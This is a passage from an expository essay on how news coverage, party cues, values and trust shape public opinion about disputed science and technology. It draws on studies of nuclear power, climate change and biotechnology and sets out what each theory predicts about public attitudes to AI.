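| Issue-attention cycle | Interest surges, then costs become apparent | Interest falls, but new agencies often remain |
| Social amplification | Concern usually rises, but can fall | Concern can last, along with lawsuits, laws and stigma |
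| False balance | More people think the experts are evenly split | People may go on thinking so |

News coverage can collapse. CIDRAP's *Keeping tabs on H5N1 media coverage* (2007) counted 878 general news stories about H5N1 bird flu in 50 major newspapers in October 2005, but only 16 in April 2007. Concern sometimes falls too. Craig Trumbo compared American news about global warming from 1981 to 1992 with the responses of several groups, and according to NASW's *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*, coverage and concern both peaked between 1989 and 1990 and then declined.

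However, people can think less about an issue without changing their position on it. In *The Countryside in 1980*, Clifford and Lowe (1980) observed that Britain's widespread alarm about the environment had diminished since the early 1970s, while support for the environmental movement remained strong. This pattern fits Downs's account much better than Mazur's.

### Gutteling's test

Many authors cited Mazur's hypothesis over the next two decades, but according to Gutteling nobody published new data on it. Gutteling used material from an international research project on biotechnology that had recorded both what the media reported and how the public reacted. Gutteling could therefore compare the two directly instead of inferring the public mood from demonstrations. The data did not support the hypothesis.

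Biotechnology may be an unusually hard case for this view, because the word covers very different things. Allum, Bauer and colleagues report in *Biotechnology and the European public* that in 1999 Europeans widely opposed genetically modified food but still viewed medical uses of biotechnology favourably. A count of all biotechnology stories would mix the two. A defender of Mazur could reasonably reply that only stories about food should count, because food was the part in dispute. But the defender would then be conceding that the subject of the stories matters as well as their number.

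Later research points the same way. In *Can media monitoring be a proxy for public opinion about technoscientific controversies?*, Neresini and Lorenzet (2016) compared Italian coverage of nuclear power from 1992 to 2012 with opinion surveys. They first tested the amount of coverage alone, then measured how often the articles used words associated with risk and danger. The second measure tracked public opposition very closely. This partly supports Mazur, because a balanced article about whether reactors are safe also contains many such words. But it suggests that stories about electricity prices would not have the same effect as an equal number of stories about leaks. *Il rischio alimentare in prima pagina* (2017) applied a similar risk index to Italian food coverage and reports that the few earlier tests of Mazur's hypothesis found a rather weak relationship.

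Content also mattered in Japan, where researchers surveyed people before and after the November 2018 news that a Chinese scientist had helped create gene-edited twins. *Increased awareness and decreased acceptance of genome-editing technology* reports that people who had seen coverage of medical uses were more likely to view gene editing favourably, by 26 percentage points in 2018 and 14 in 2019. Those who had seen coverage of its use on human embryos were more likely to view it unfavourably, by 12 points in 2018 and 29 in 2019. People choose what they read, so some of these differences may have existed before they saw the coverage. Still, if only the amount of coverage mattered, both kinds of story should have made people more hostile.

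Researchers also emphasise different things about fracking, the practice of breaking up underground rock to release gas. Mazur's *Technical Controversies over Public Policy* follows a chapter on the quantity-of-coverage theory with one on fracking. *No Fracking Way!*, by Vasi, Walker and colleagues, instead traces how one documentary, *Gasland*, reshaped public discussion. A popular film increases coverage and also gives people a particular picture of the danger, so the two effects are hard to separate.

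France is the most difficult case for Mazur's view. Support for nuclear power dipped after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, then rose from 50% that October to 66% in May 2012, while coverage was historically high. Brouard, Gougou and colleagues (2013), in *A Campaign Effect*, explain this partly by how politicians took up and reframed the issue during a presidential campaign.

### Do the news and the public both follow events?

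A reactor accident frightens people and increases news coverage, so coverage and opposition to nuclear power would rise together even if the amount of coverage had no effect on opinion. To separate the effect of coverage from that of the danger itself, researchers need cases where coverage changed but the danger did not, or where the two moved in opposite directions.

Mazur (2009), in *American Generation of Environmental Warnings*, found that reporting on bird flu rose and fell almost simultaneously in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland and Australia. International concern surged in October 2005 because officials in Washington were rushing to prepare for a possible pandemic. The World Health Organization confirmed more human cases in 2006 than in 2005, so the later drop in coverage didn't mean the disease had gone away. Similarly, Mazur (2019), in *Global Warming in the Fickle News*,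 found that coverage of climate change and public concern about it have gone up and down since 1988 while warming has steadily worsened. O'Donnell and Rice cite a study by Christine Ader in which coverage of pollution and concern about it both rose while pollution itself fell.

These cases make it unlikely that the public is simply responding to the danger. But the public and journalists could both be responding to something else, such as a president's speech or a campaign.

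A randomised experiment can rule that out. Gary King of Harvard and two former students arranged for news outlets to publish stories on national policy topics at times the researchers chose at random. The Harvard Gazette reports that stories in three outlets, even small or medium-sized ones, could dramatically increase how much people across the country discussed a topic. Because the timing was random, outside events cannot explain the increase. This is strong evidence for agenda-setting but much weaker evidence for Mazur's view, because talking about a policy is different from opposing it. The stories could also change the partisan balance of the discussion, which again suggests that content matters.

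Other people may influence opinion more than the news does. A study of American counties between 1990 and 2024, co-written by Wang, found that social pressure affected opinion on climate change much more than the media did. But climate change is an old and politically divisive issue, and Mazur's hypothesis may work better for a technology that most people have only just heard of.

### What this view predicts

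If Mazur is right, opposition to AI should rise during a month of heavy coverage and fall afterwards, even if AI is no safer and no expert or politician has changed position. The other views don't predict this decline, because someone who has learned that researchers disagree should still know it after the headlines stop, and a drop in coverage does not change anyone's party or values.

Attempts to reassure the public should also backfire. If an AI company publicises its safety tests and a critic disputes them, the resulting coverage should raise opposition even if most of it favours the company. Opposition should rise most among people who follow the news closely, whether or not they change their estimate of how many researchers are worried.

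Before, during and after the surge, a pollster would have to ask comparable samples the same question about whether they support or oppose the technology. Asking whether AI is the country's most important problem would not be enough, since Downs also expects the share of people who say it is to fall.

The hardest part of testing Mazur's view may be finding a month with little coverage. Anderson, Brossard and Scheufele (2012), in *News coverage of controversial emerging technologies*, examined a nanotechnology story that English-language newspapers almost ignored but online media covered more widely, and suggested that online media may not follow the same attention cycle as print. If coverage of AI moves online instead of fading, the number of newspaper articles would fall even though readers saw as much coverage as before, so steady opposition would not prove Mazur wrong.

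## The view that people follow their party's leaders

According to the third view, people learn what to think about a scientific dispute from their party's politicians. Most people have no fixed opinion on a subject they have never studied, but many support a party. An *elite cue* is a signal from a politician or party about which side supporters should take, such as a senator's speech against a bill. Following such cues can be as sensible as following experts. Someone who has agreed with a party about taxes and schools for twenty years has some reason to trust it on carbon permits, and following it takes less time than studying the subject.

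### Receive, accept, sample

The political scientist John Zaller gave this view its standard form in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. He thought people have a loose collection of "considerations", meaning reasons for deciding an issue one way or the other. He doubted that they already have one true opinion on each issue when a pollster asks about it. His model has three steps.

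People first *receive* messages, and those who pay more attention to politics receive more of them. They then *accept* or reject each message. They tend to reject the ones that clash with their loyalties and values, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. A Republican who doesn't know which party wants a carbon tax can't reject the tax for being a Democratic policy. Finally, when a pollster asks their opinion, people *sample* from the considerations that come to mind most easily, which are usually the most recent.

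If a person has L liberal considerations and C conservative ones on an issue, the chance of a liberal answer is L/(L + C). With three liberal considerations and one conservative one, the person will give the liberal answer 75% of the time. The same person may therefore answer differently next month without having changed their mind.

In the chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, Zaller acknowledges that this account of how people think is not fully accurate. He wanted a model simple enough to test on ordinary polls.

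### When leaders agree and when they split

In a hypothetical country with two parties, the Blues and the Reds, half of each party's voters follow politics closely and half barely follow it. At first, 50% of every group supports a new law. Political messages about the law then reach 80% of the attentive voters and 20% of the inattentive ones.

If the leaders of both parties support the law, nobody has a partisan reason to resist the message, so every opponent who hears it changes sides. Among 100 attentive voters, 40 of the 50 opponents hear it, and support rises from 50 to 90. Among 100 inattentive voters, only 10 of the 50 opponents hear it, and support rises to 60.

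Now suppose the Blue leaders support the law and the Red leaders oppose it, and voters accept only their own side's message. Support again rises to 90% among attentive Blues but falls to 10% among attentive Reds.

| Support for the law | Attentive Blues | Attentive Reds | Inattentive Blues | Inattentive Reds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leaders agree | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
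| Leaders split | 90% | 10% | 60% | 40% |

The split produces a gap of 80 points among attentive voters and 20 among the rest. The second gap would probably be smaller in practice, because some inattentive voters would accept the other party's message without noticing whose it was.

Zaller's example of agreement is Richard Nixon's surprise announcement of wage and price controls in 1971, which commentators of all political leanings praised. In *The mainstream and polarization effects*, another chapter of the book, he reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while the general public became only about 10 points more favourable. The figures fit the model, but Republican activists may simply have been loyal to a Republican president, regardless of what others in Washington thought.

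The Vietnam War is better evidence. In 1964 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to authorise military force, and politicians of both parties supported the war. Over the next two years an antiwar message emerged, but it was much quieter than the official one. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, recalls that the best-informed liberals turned against the war in this period, while moderately informed liberals became more supportive of it. If all liberals had been reasoning from the same values to the same conclusion, the two groups should have moved in the same direction. In the model, the groups diverged because only the most attentive liberals were receiving the antiwar message.

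By 2008, the second pattern had spread to a wide range of issues. On taxes, Iraq, abortion, health insurance, handguns and global warming, the gap between Republican and Democratic voters was widest among the best informed. Within the best-informed quarter, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. It is hard to think of an argument that connects the two positions. Zaller concedes that a single survey cannot rule out that people reason from their own values, but he thinks cues are the only plausible explanation for the pattern across such varied issues.

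### Where scientists come in

Under this model, a dispute among scientists matters to most voters once politicians take sides on it. Few people hear what scientists say to each other, and those who do may not know which side suits people like them. A party leader reaches far more people and also shows supporters which side suits them.

Zaller originally gave experts a larger role. His 1992 book contains a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, where experts study problems and their conclusions spread through politicians to the public. Twenty years later he wrote that this idea had "not stood the test of time". Opinion might still flow from the top down, but "science-minded elites are not the top". He now thought that interest groups and activists start most new party disputes, by helping to choose candidates who share their concerns. In the American conflict over abortion, for example,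 feminists gained influence among Democrats and religious conservatives among Republicans. The parties then offered voters a clear choice that had very little to do with scientific findings.

### Climate change

Climate change is the standard example because the parties moved apart while scientists largely agreed. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives the share of Americans who attribute rising temperatures more to human pollution than to natural changes:

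| | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% |

The gap between the parties grew from 20 points to 62. The gap in worry about warming also grew. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about it. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, and in 2026 the Republican figure was 6%.

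The Pew Research Center found a somewhat smaller gap that year. Its respondents could also answer that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that three-quarters of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributed warming to human activity. On policy, Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. The parties have been at least 51 points apart on that question throughout the ten years Pew has asked it.

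These polls question different people each time, so some of the change may come from people switching parties. Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017) provides more direct evidence that politicians' statements played a part. It found that in the 1990s, before the media presented warming as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Later, following the news became perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts. The United States was also the only country compared where political interest was associated with both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

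Tesler used evolution as a comparison. Scientists agree about it too, and many American conservatives reject it, but conservatives' exposure to political news made no difference to whether they rejected it. Party leaders evidently don't control every opinion that divides their supporters.

The cues that made Republicans sceptical may have come largely from Democrats. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 polls with an automated analysis of news content, and found that climate scepticism was linked to what party leaders, especially Democrats, said in the news. They think Republicans were reacting against the other side, and an experiment with 3,000 Americans supported this. If they are right, paid efforts to spread doubt were only part of the reason Republicans stopped trusting the science, and a politician who campaigns hard for a scientific cause can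 reduce support for it among opponents.

### The same advice from different experts

In 2012, Guisinger and Saunders ran nine experiments on about 2,000 Americans to separate the effect of a message from the effect of its source (*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, 2016). The control group read only a short description of each policy. The other three groups also read the same expert opinion, attributed to experts with no party label in one group, to Democratic experts in another and to Republican experts in the third.

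One experiment was about cap and trade, in which a government limits total greenhouse gas emissions and companies trade permits to emit. It had begun as a Republican idea, but by 2012 its political support came mainly from Democrats. Another was about whether the United States should keep its policy of not retaliating against China for allegedly manipulating its currency, an issue on which the parties differed little. The experts supported both policies. Guisinger and Saunders' statistical estimates imply roughly these levels of agreement among Democrats:

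| Who gave the opinion | Keep the China policy | Adopt cap and trade |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 13% | 59% |
| Experts with no party label | 36% | 60% |
| Democratic experts | 29% | 58% |
| Republican experts | 25% | 47% |

Each group contained only about 235 Democrats, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, any expert, even a Republican one, could persuade Democrats on the Chinese currency. On cap and trade, neutral experts swayed neither Democrats nor Republicans. Learning that Republican experts liked the policy put some Democrats off it. Among Republicans in the control group, opponents outnumbered supporters by about 3.5 to 1, and an endorsement from Republican experts halved that ratio.

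This result complicates the claim that scientists have little direct influence. They can persuade people of both parties if the parties have not yet divided on the issue and people hear them. Most scientists lack the guaranteed audience that the experiment provided.

Party cues may also be weaker in ordinary news than in experiments. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte took 70 real articles about political proposals and made a second version of each without the party cues. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Real articles explain the policy as well as who supports it, and their cues are often less obvious. But readers in the experiment saw the cues briefly, while Americans have heard each party's views on climate change for decades.

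### When voters don't follow

Some voters leave a party instead of adopting its position. Zaller describes research by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who followed the same Americans from 1982 to 1997, as the parties divided over abortion. Views on abortion were almost as stable as party loyalty, which is unusually stable. Women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, were more likely than men to change their party instead of their view.

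People also resist cues on other issues that matter to them. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* surveyed people twice and found that cues moved them less on issues they had earlier called important. *Do voters follow?* tracked Norwegian opinion in four surveys around a 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Voters did not automatically change their position when their party did.

Even voters who adopt the party's position may not care much about it. Zaller says the political scientist Gabriel Lenz has perhaps the best evidence that presidents and candidates can persuade their supporters to agree with them on major issues. But Lenz found that these voters gave their new opinions little weight when choosing a candidate.

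Politicians can also follow the public. In 1963 President Kennedy privately told a journalist that "we don't have a prayer of staying in Vietnam", but that he could not let the communists have it and still win re-election. Polls at the time did not show that voters cared so much, but Kennedy expected them to once Republicans attacked him for losing Vietnam. Zaller had used agreement among leaders to explain public support for the war, but those leaders were themselves acting on a guess about the public. He now accepts that politicians follow such hidden opinion more often than his book allowed, and that cues therefore influence the public less than he had thought.

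The effect of a party cue depends on the issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, compared cue effects across 34 American policies and found large differences. One likely reason is that people are more familiar with some issues than others. In an experiment that LSE (2019) describes, Democrats choosing between sales and income taxes supported whichever their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found in two large experiments that information about a policy weakened the effect of party cues but thinking harder did not. People seem to rely on cues because they lack facts about the policy.

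### What this view predicts

Most voters know little about AI or the details of AI policy, so they should be strongly influenced by their party's leaders if those leaders take clear positions. As long as party leaders say little about the danger, or disagree within their own parties, Democrats and Republicans should give similar answers, and a warning from a famous researcher should not divide them. Once the leaders split along party lines, voters should too, with the widest gap among people who follow politics closely. Donald Trump's dismissal of fears about AI as a "hoax" in September 2026 could start such a split, but only if other Republicans repeated it and Democrats took the opposite side.

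A poll that reports only the national average could miss these shifts, since a rise among Democrats and an equal fall among Republicans would cancel out. Pollsters would need to separate respondents by party and by how closely they follow politics, and repeat the questions after leaders speak. The gap could also open before any Republican leader speaks on the issue, if Democrats make AI safety their cause and Republican voters react against it.

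Zaller and Mazur would both expect attentive people in both parties to become more opposed to AI if leaders of both parties warned about it during a month of heavy coverage. Their predictions would differ if the leaders were reassuring while the coverage continued. Mazur would still expect opposition to rise, but Zaller's model implies that it should fall, most of all among the people who read the most news.

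## The view that people judge by values, trust and experience

A toxicologist can estimate how many people a pesticide will kill, but toxicology can't settle whether cheaper food is worth those deaths, or whether someone should have asked the people who live beside the fields. According to the fourth view, the public judges a disputed technology largely by questions like these, and has its own evidence about them. People remember what a company promised last time, and can often tell who would lose a job and who would profit. They hear experts, journalists and politicians, but decide for themselves whom to believe.

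Judging by values, trust and experience is a reasonable way to handle an expert dispute. Someone who can't tell which of two scientists is right about a reactor can still find out who employs them and whether either has been badly wrong before. Better information may not end the argument, because, as the National Academies point out, people can understand the science and recognise a technology's benefits but still think the risks too great or its use unethical.

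### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to find out what people mean when they call something risky. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked students, members of the League of Women Voters and a business club, and professional risk assessors to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Each person ranked them, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky as the least risky.

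The experts' risk scores closely matched the number of people each activity killed in a year, but the other groups' scores matched it only moderately. Students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest activity, while the experts thought it much less risky.

Fear of a catastrophe explained much of that difference. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. It put the odds against such an accident in the next year at about two million to one.

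All four groups also rated the 30 items on nine traits, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable traits. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents found them more familiar and dreaded them much less.

Many of the traits went together. For example, a risk that people took voluntarily usually seemed well known and controllable. Slovic and colleagues therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping ratings with a few underlying dimensions, and found that two were enough. After further studies with more hazards and traits, Slovic called them *dread risk* and *unknown risk* in his review *Perception of risk* (1987). A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom it harms.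 It scores high on the unknown dimension if it is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

The experts rated the traits much as everyone else did, but their ratings were unrelated to their risk scores. They could see that nuclear power was involuntary and dreaded, but they did not count this as risk. The groups were partly disagreeing about what the word "risk" should cover, so a more accurate death toll would not have fully reconciled them. An open quarrel between experts could even make a technology seem riskier, because it shows that nobody fully understands the danger.

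For the students and League members, ratings of dread and deadliness, combined with their own estimates of deaths, predicted the risk scores almost perfectly. But these were average scores for 30 hazards, so the result helps explain why nuclear power worries people more than lawnmowers do, but not why it worries one person more than another.

### Cultural cognition

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan tried to explain the differences between people with *cultural cognition*, his theory that people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit the values of their groups. He measures those values on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to putting the community first. People who favour hierarchy and individualism tend to respect business leaders and dislike interference with them, so they have a motive to doubt that industry is harming the environment. People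 who favour equality and community already distrust industry, so they have a motive to believe that it is causing harm.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, tested this against the idea that people worry too little about the climate because they don't understand the science. They asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and ability to reason with numbers. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, though they should have been more worried if ignorance were the problem. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, the less concerned respondents answered 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly on average, and the more concerned 12.3.

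Values made far more difference. Hierarchical individualists, who scored in the top half of both the hierarchy and individualism scales, rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while egalitarian communitarians, who scored in the bottom half of both, rated it at 7.4. The gap was wider among people who knew more science. Higher test scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). Kahan and colleagues found the same widening for nuclear power.

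They suggest that this is sensible behaviour for an individual, though bad for society. One person's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the person may lose friends over it. Colleagues might avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. People who are good at science are also better at finding evidence for what their group believes and explaining away the rest.

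The explanation goes well beyond the data, and Kahan and colleagues call it provisional. The correlations within each group are tiny and account for roughly 1% of the differences in concern. The averages of 3.15 and 7.4 leave out people with mixed values. The National Academies suggest that much of the American public may be too moderate for group values to affect them this way.

Kahan's results suggest that cultural cognition is more than party loyalty. The average respondent in both of his groups was a political independent, leaning Republican in one and Democratic in the other. Yet the gap between the groups was larger than the gap that political orientation alone would predict even between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

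The theory also presents a problem for the gateway belief model. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) describes a study in which people judged whether fictional scientists with impressive credentials were experts. The scientists' conclusions were varied at random, and participants were more likely to accept a scientist as an expert if the conclusion suited their values. If people count experts this way, both sides can sincerely believe that most scientists agree with them, and the consensus they perceive is partly a result of their opinions. But a strong version of the theory implies that telling people about a consensus should drive them further apart, and this has mostly not happened. Republicans in the 2015 climate experiment, for example, moved towards the scientists' view.

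### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Scientists and political leaders said the effects would be negligible. Six weeks later, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but the government extended it indefinitely. The sociologist Brian Wynne describes long interviews with the farmers in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992).

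The scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. Cumbria's hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so it went from the soil into the grass and back into the lambs. The scientists advised farmers to keep their animals because they expected the contamination to fall soon. Farmers who did missed the deadline for compensation.

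The farmers could also see that the experts knew little about sheep. Officials told them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pasture, but there was so little of it that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". To test whether a mineral could bind the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

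Many farmers came to doubt that the caesium was from Chernobyl. The area still under restrictions formed a crescent almost centred on Sellafield, a nuclear complex formerly called Windscale, where a reactor burned for days in 1957. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by comparing two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other. The ratio of the slower-decaying form to the faster one was about ten to one in old material from Sellafield and two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl.

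When Wynne's team asked farmers why they didn't accept this, many talked about the 1957 fire. The interviewers at first thought the farmers weren't answering the question, but then realised they were explaining that they didn't trust the people making the claim because the authorities had kept much about the fire secret. The farmers were partly right, as scientists later admitted that only about half the caesium was from Chernobyl and the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the fire.

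Wynne used the interviews to list the ways in which lay people judge scientists, none of which requires understanding the chemistry of caesium. They ask whether earlier predictions came true and whether the scientists use what other people know in their claims and experiments. They notice if scientists sound more certain than anyone could be or won't admit mistakes. They also want to know who the scientists work for, and they connect the present case with past ones that the scientists consider irrelevant.

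*Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, called the results of a book containing Wynne's study "hardly surprising" because they showed local people struggling with science and distrusting experts. That overlooks the most interesting finding, that the farmers noticed mistakes the experts had missed. A better objection is that few people know as much about the technologies that worry them as these farmers knew about sheep.

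### How people explain their views of AI

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 published AI researchers. The researchers were much more optimistic than the public, particularly about medical care, the economy and education, so Americans have not simply adopted their outlook.

The reasons people give are often about work, control and who is in charge. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that concerns focused on job loss, privacy and control, and that people who saw AI as a threat to employment tended to view it more negatively. Some Americans worried about the use of AI by companies they did not trust, such as Facebook. Japanese respondents opposed using AI to raise children because they thought humans should do it, an objection that safety tests could not resolve.

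For Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2,519 American adults answered an online survey in October 2025. The table shows the share of some groups who chose one of the top two of five answers when asked how risky and how beneficial AI will be for society:

| Group | Risky | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 49% | 27% |
| Republicans | 47% | 29% |
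| High school education or less | 48% | 21% |
| Four-year degree or more | 48% | 28% |
| Low confidence in science | 53% | 18% |
| High confidence in science | 48% | 37% |
| Aged 18–25 | 57% | 24% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44% | 20% |

People with more education or more confidence in science expected more benefits from AI, but they saw about as much risk as others did. Perceived risk varied more with age than with party. Most respondents (59%) agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, though only about a quarter thought creating AI was morally wrong regardless of the benefits. On average, respondents thought 57% of future debate on AI policy should focus on the science and 42% on the public's values.

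A 2025 survey of Americans, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, identifies the three things in its title as key influences on attitudes to AI. Trust has several parts. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected the metaphors people use for AI, measured trust by asking people whether they expected AI to be accurate, to benefit most people and to be safe to use. Someone could expect AI to be accurate without expecting it to benefit most people.

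Even people who work in AI argue partly about values. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified whether to speed up or slow down AI development as one of the main debates. The professionals also struggled with how to assign responsibility for AI's effects on society.

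### Can values explain a sudden change?

People's opinions of AI can change faster than their values do. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. It seems unlikely that so many young people's values changed in that time.

Wynne would answer that people who seem calm may still be distrustful. After the 1957 fire, Cumbrian farmers poured away contaminated milk without open protest, and they mostly stayed out of a 1977 inquiry into expanding the plant. Many had relatives or neighbours who worked there, so they kept their doubts to themselves. When the restrictions threatened their livelihoods, they seemed suddenly hostile, but their thinking may have changed only a little. Wynne notes that an attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows".

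This may be true of the farmers, but someone can claim after any sudden change that the distrust was there all along. To support that claim, researchers would need to have found the distrust beforehand.

A simpler answer is that people can apply the same values to new circumstances. A student who has always wanted a secure job may turn against AI once employers start using it for entry-level work. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in the same year, while the share with at least some trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Familiarity with AI increased in every age group, so knowing more about it evidently didn't reassure them. These figures fit the fourth view, but they don't show what caused the change, and a year of alarming news could explain all of them. The objection does succeed against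 an explanation based on values alone, so trust and experience have to explain most of any rapid change.

### Where its predictions differ

If this view is right, many people who expect to lose their jobs, or who object that nobody consulted them, would still oppose advanced AI even if nearly all AI researchers came to agree that it was safe. Under the gateway model, that agreement should reduce public concern. This view also implies that giving workers a real say in how their employer uses AI should reduce their opposition, even if researchers, newspapers and politicians carried on as before.

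Two people who support the same party and read the same news should also come to disagree about AI if only one of them sees it replace colleagues. To test this, a pollster could survey the same people repeatedly, recording their values, their work and their trust in AI companies before any big news story. If the view is right, those answers should be better than party or news reading at predicting who changes their mind after the story.

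A company's record should also matter. Safety claims from a company that hid an earlier accident should persuade people less than identical claims from a company that admitted one, even if the scientists making them are equally qualified and just as many experts agree.

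## Nuclear power: did dissenting experts, coverage or accidents turn the public?

Americans widely approved of nuclear power in the 1950s, but by the late 1980s most opposed building more of it. Support has since recovered most of what it lost. Pollsters tracked opinion throughout this period, which makes it possible to check what changed before opinion did. But they asked different questions, and a person might want existing reactors to keep running without wanting new ones, or want new ones but not nearby.

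### Early approval

In February 1956, 69% of Americans said they had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community and 20% were concerned, according to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1960, 64% favoured using atomic power to produce electricity and 6% opposed it.

Scientists were already arguing in public about small doses of radiation from bomb-test fallout. The argument faded after a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, but worry about small doses remained. In the early 1960s, that worry helped local campaigners stop nuclear plants proposed for New York City and the California coast.

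### The first dissenters

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1969 they argued that the legal limits on public radiation exposure were far too high. They calculated that if every American received the permitted average dose, there would be about 17,000 extra cancer cases a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. The AEC replied that plants released only a small fraction of what the limits allowed. Both sides could be right, since the cancer estimates were based on the permitted dose rather than on what plants actually released. In 1971 the AEC proposed guidelines that would hold the dose at a plant's boundary to about a hundredth of the old limit for an individual. Walker thinks the dispute made people uneasy, especially those who could not judge the conflicting claims.

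The next dispute was about emergency cooling. Reactor fuel stays hot after a shutdown, so a plant that loses its cooling water needs an emergency supply quickly or the fuel will melt. In small-scale tests, the emergency water had failed to reach the model core. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of a few hundred people founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up the issue in 1971. The AEC held hearings in 1972 and 1973, where some of its own specialists also voiced doubts.

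The hearings got less coverage than the group's leaders, the physicist Henry Kendall and the economics student Daniel Ford, had hoped for. So in November 1972 they asked Ralph Nader, famous for his campaigns on car safety, to join them. Nader's fame got the dissenting experts a wider audience than they had reached on their own. He soon told about 3 million viewers of a television talk show that the risks of nuclear power outweighed its benefits. By one estimate that Walker cites, print coverage of nuclear issues grew by 400% between 1972 and 1976.

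Public opinion changed less than coverage did. In August 1975 a Harris poll found 63% in favour of expanding nuclear power, 19% against and 18% unsure. If this question is roughly comparable with the 1960 one, support had hardly fallen, and most of the new opponents were people who would earlier have had no view. The same poll found much weaker support for building a particular plant if Nader opposed it. Many people trusted him, though he was neither a nuclear expert nor a party leader.

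### Competing experts in 1975 and 1976

Both sides tried to show that scientists supported them. In January 1975 the physicist Hans Bethe and 33 other scientists, 11 of them Nobel laureates, declared that there was "no reasonable alternative" to more nuclear power. At their press conference, Nader handed out a letter from eight scientists, five of them laureates, who opposed a rapid expansion. The Union of Concerned Scientists then collected about 2,300 signatures for a drastic cut in new nuclear construction, and the American Nuclear Society, whose members worked in the field, collected more than 32,000 for nuclear power and coal. Judging by signatures alone, most experts favoured nuclear power.

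The government also tried to settle the question of safety by estimating the risk. For the Reactor Safety Study, published in final form in October 1975, Norman Rasmussen of MIT and a large team traced how pumps, valves and operators could fail, estimated the likelihood of each failure and combined the results. They put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought that very few meltdowns would kill many people. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

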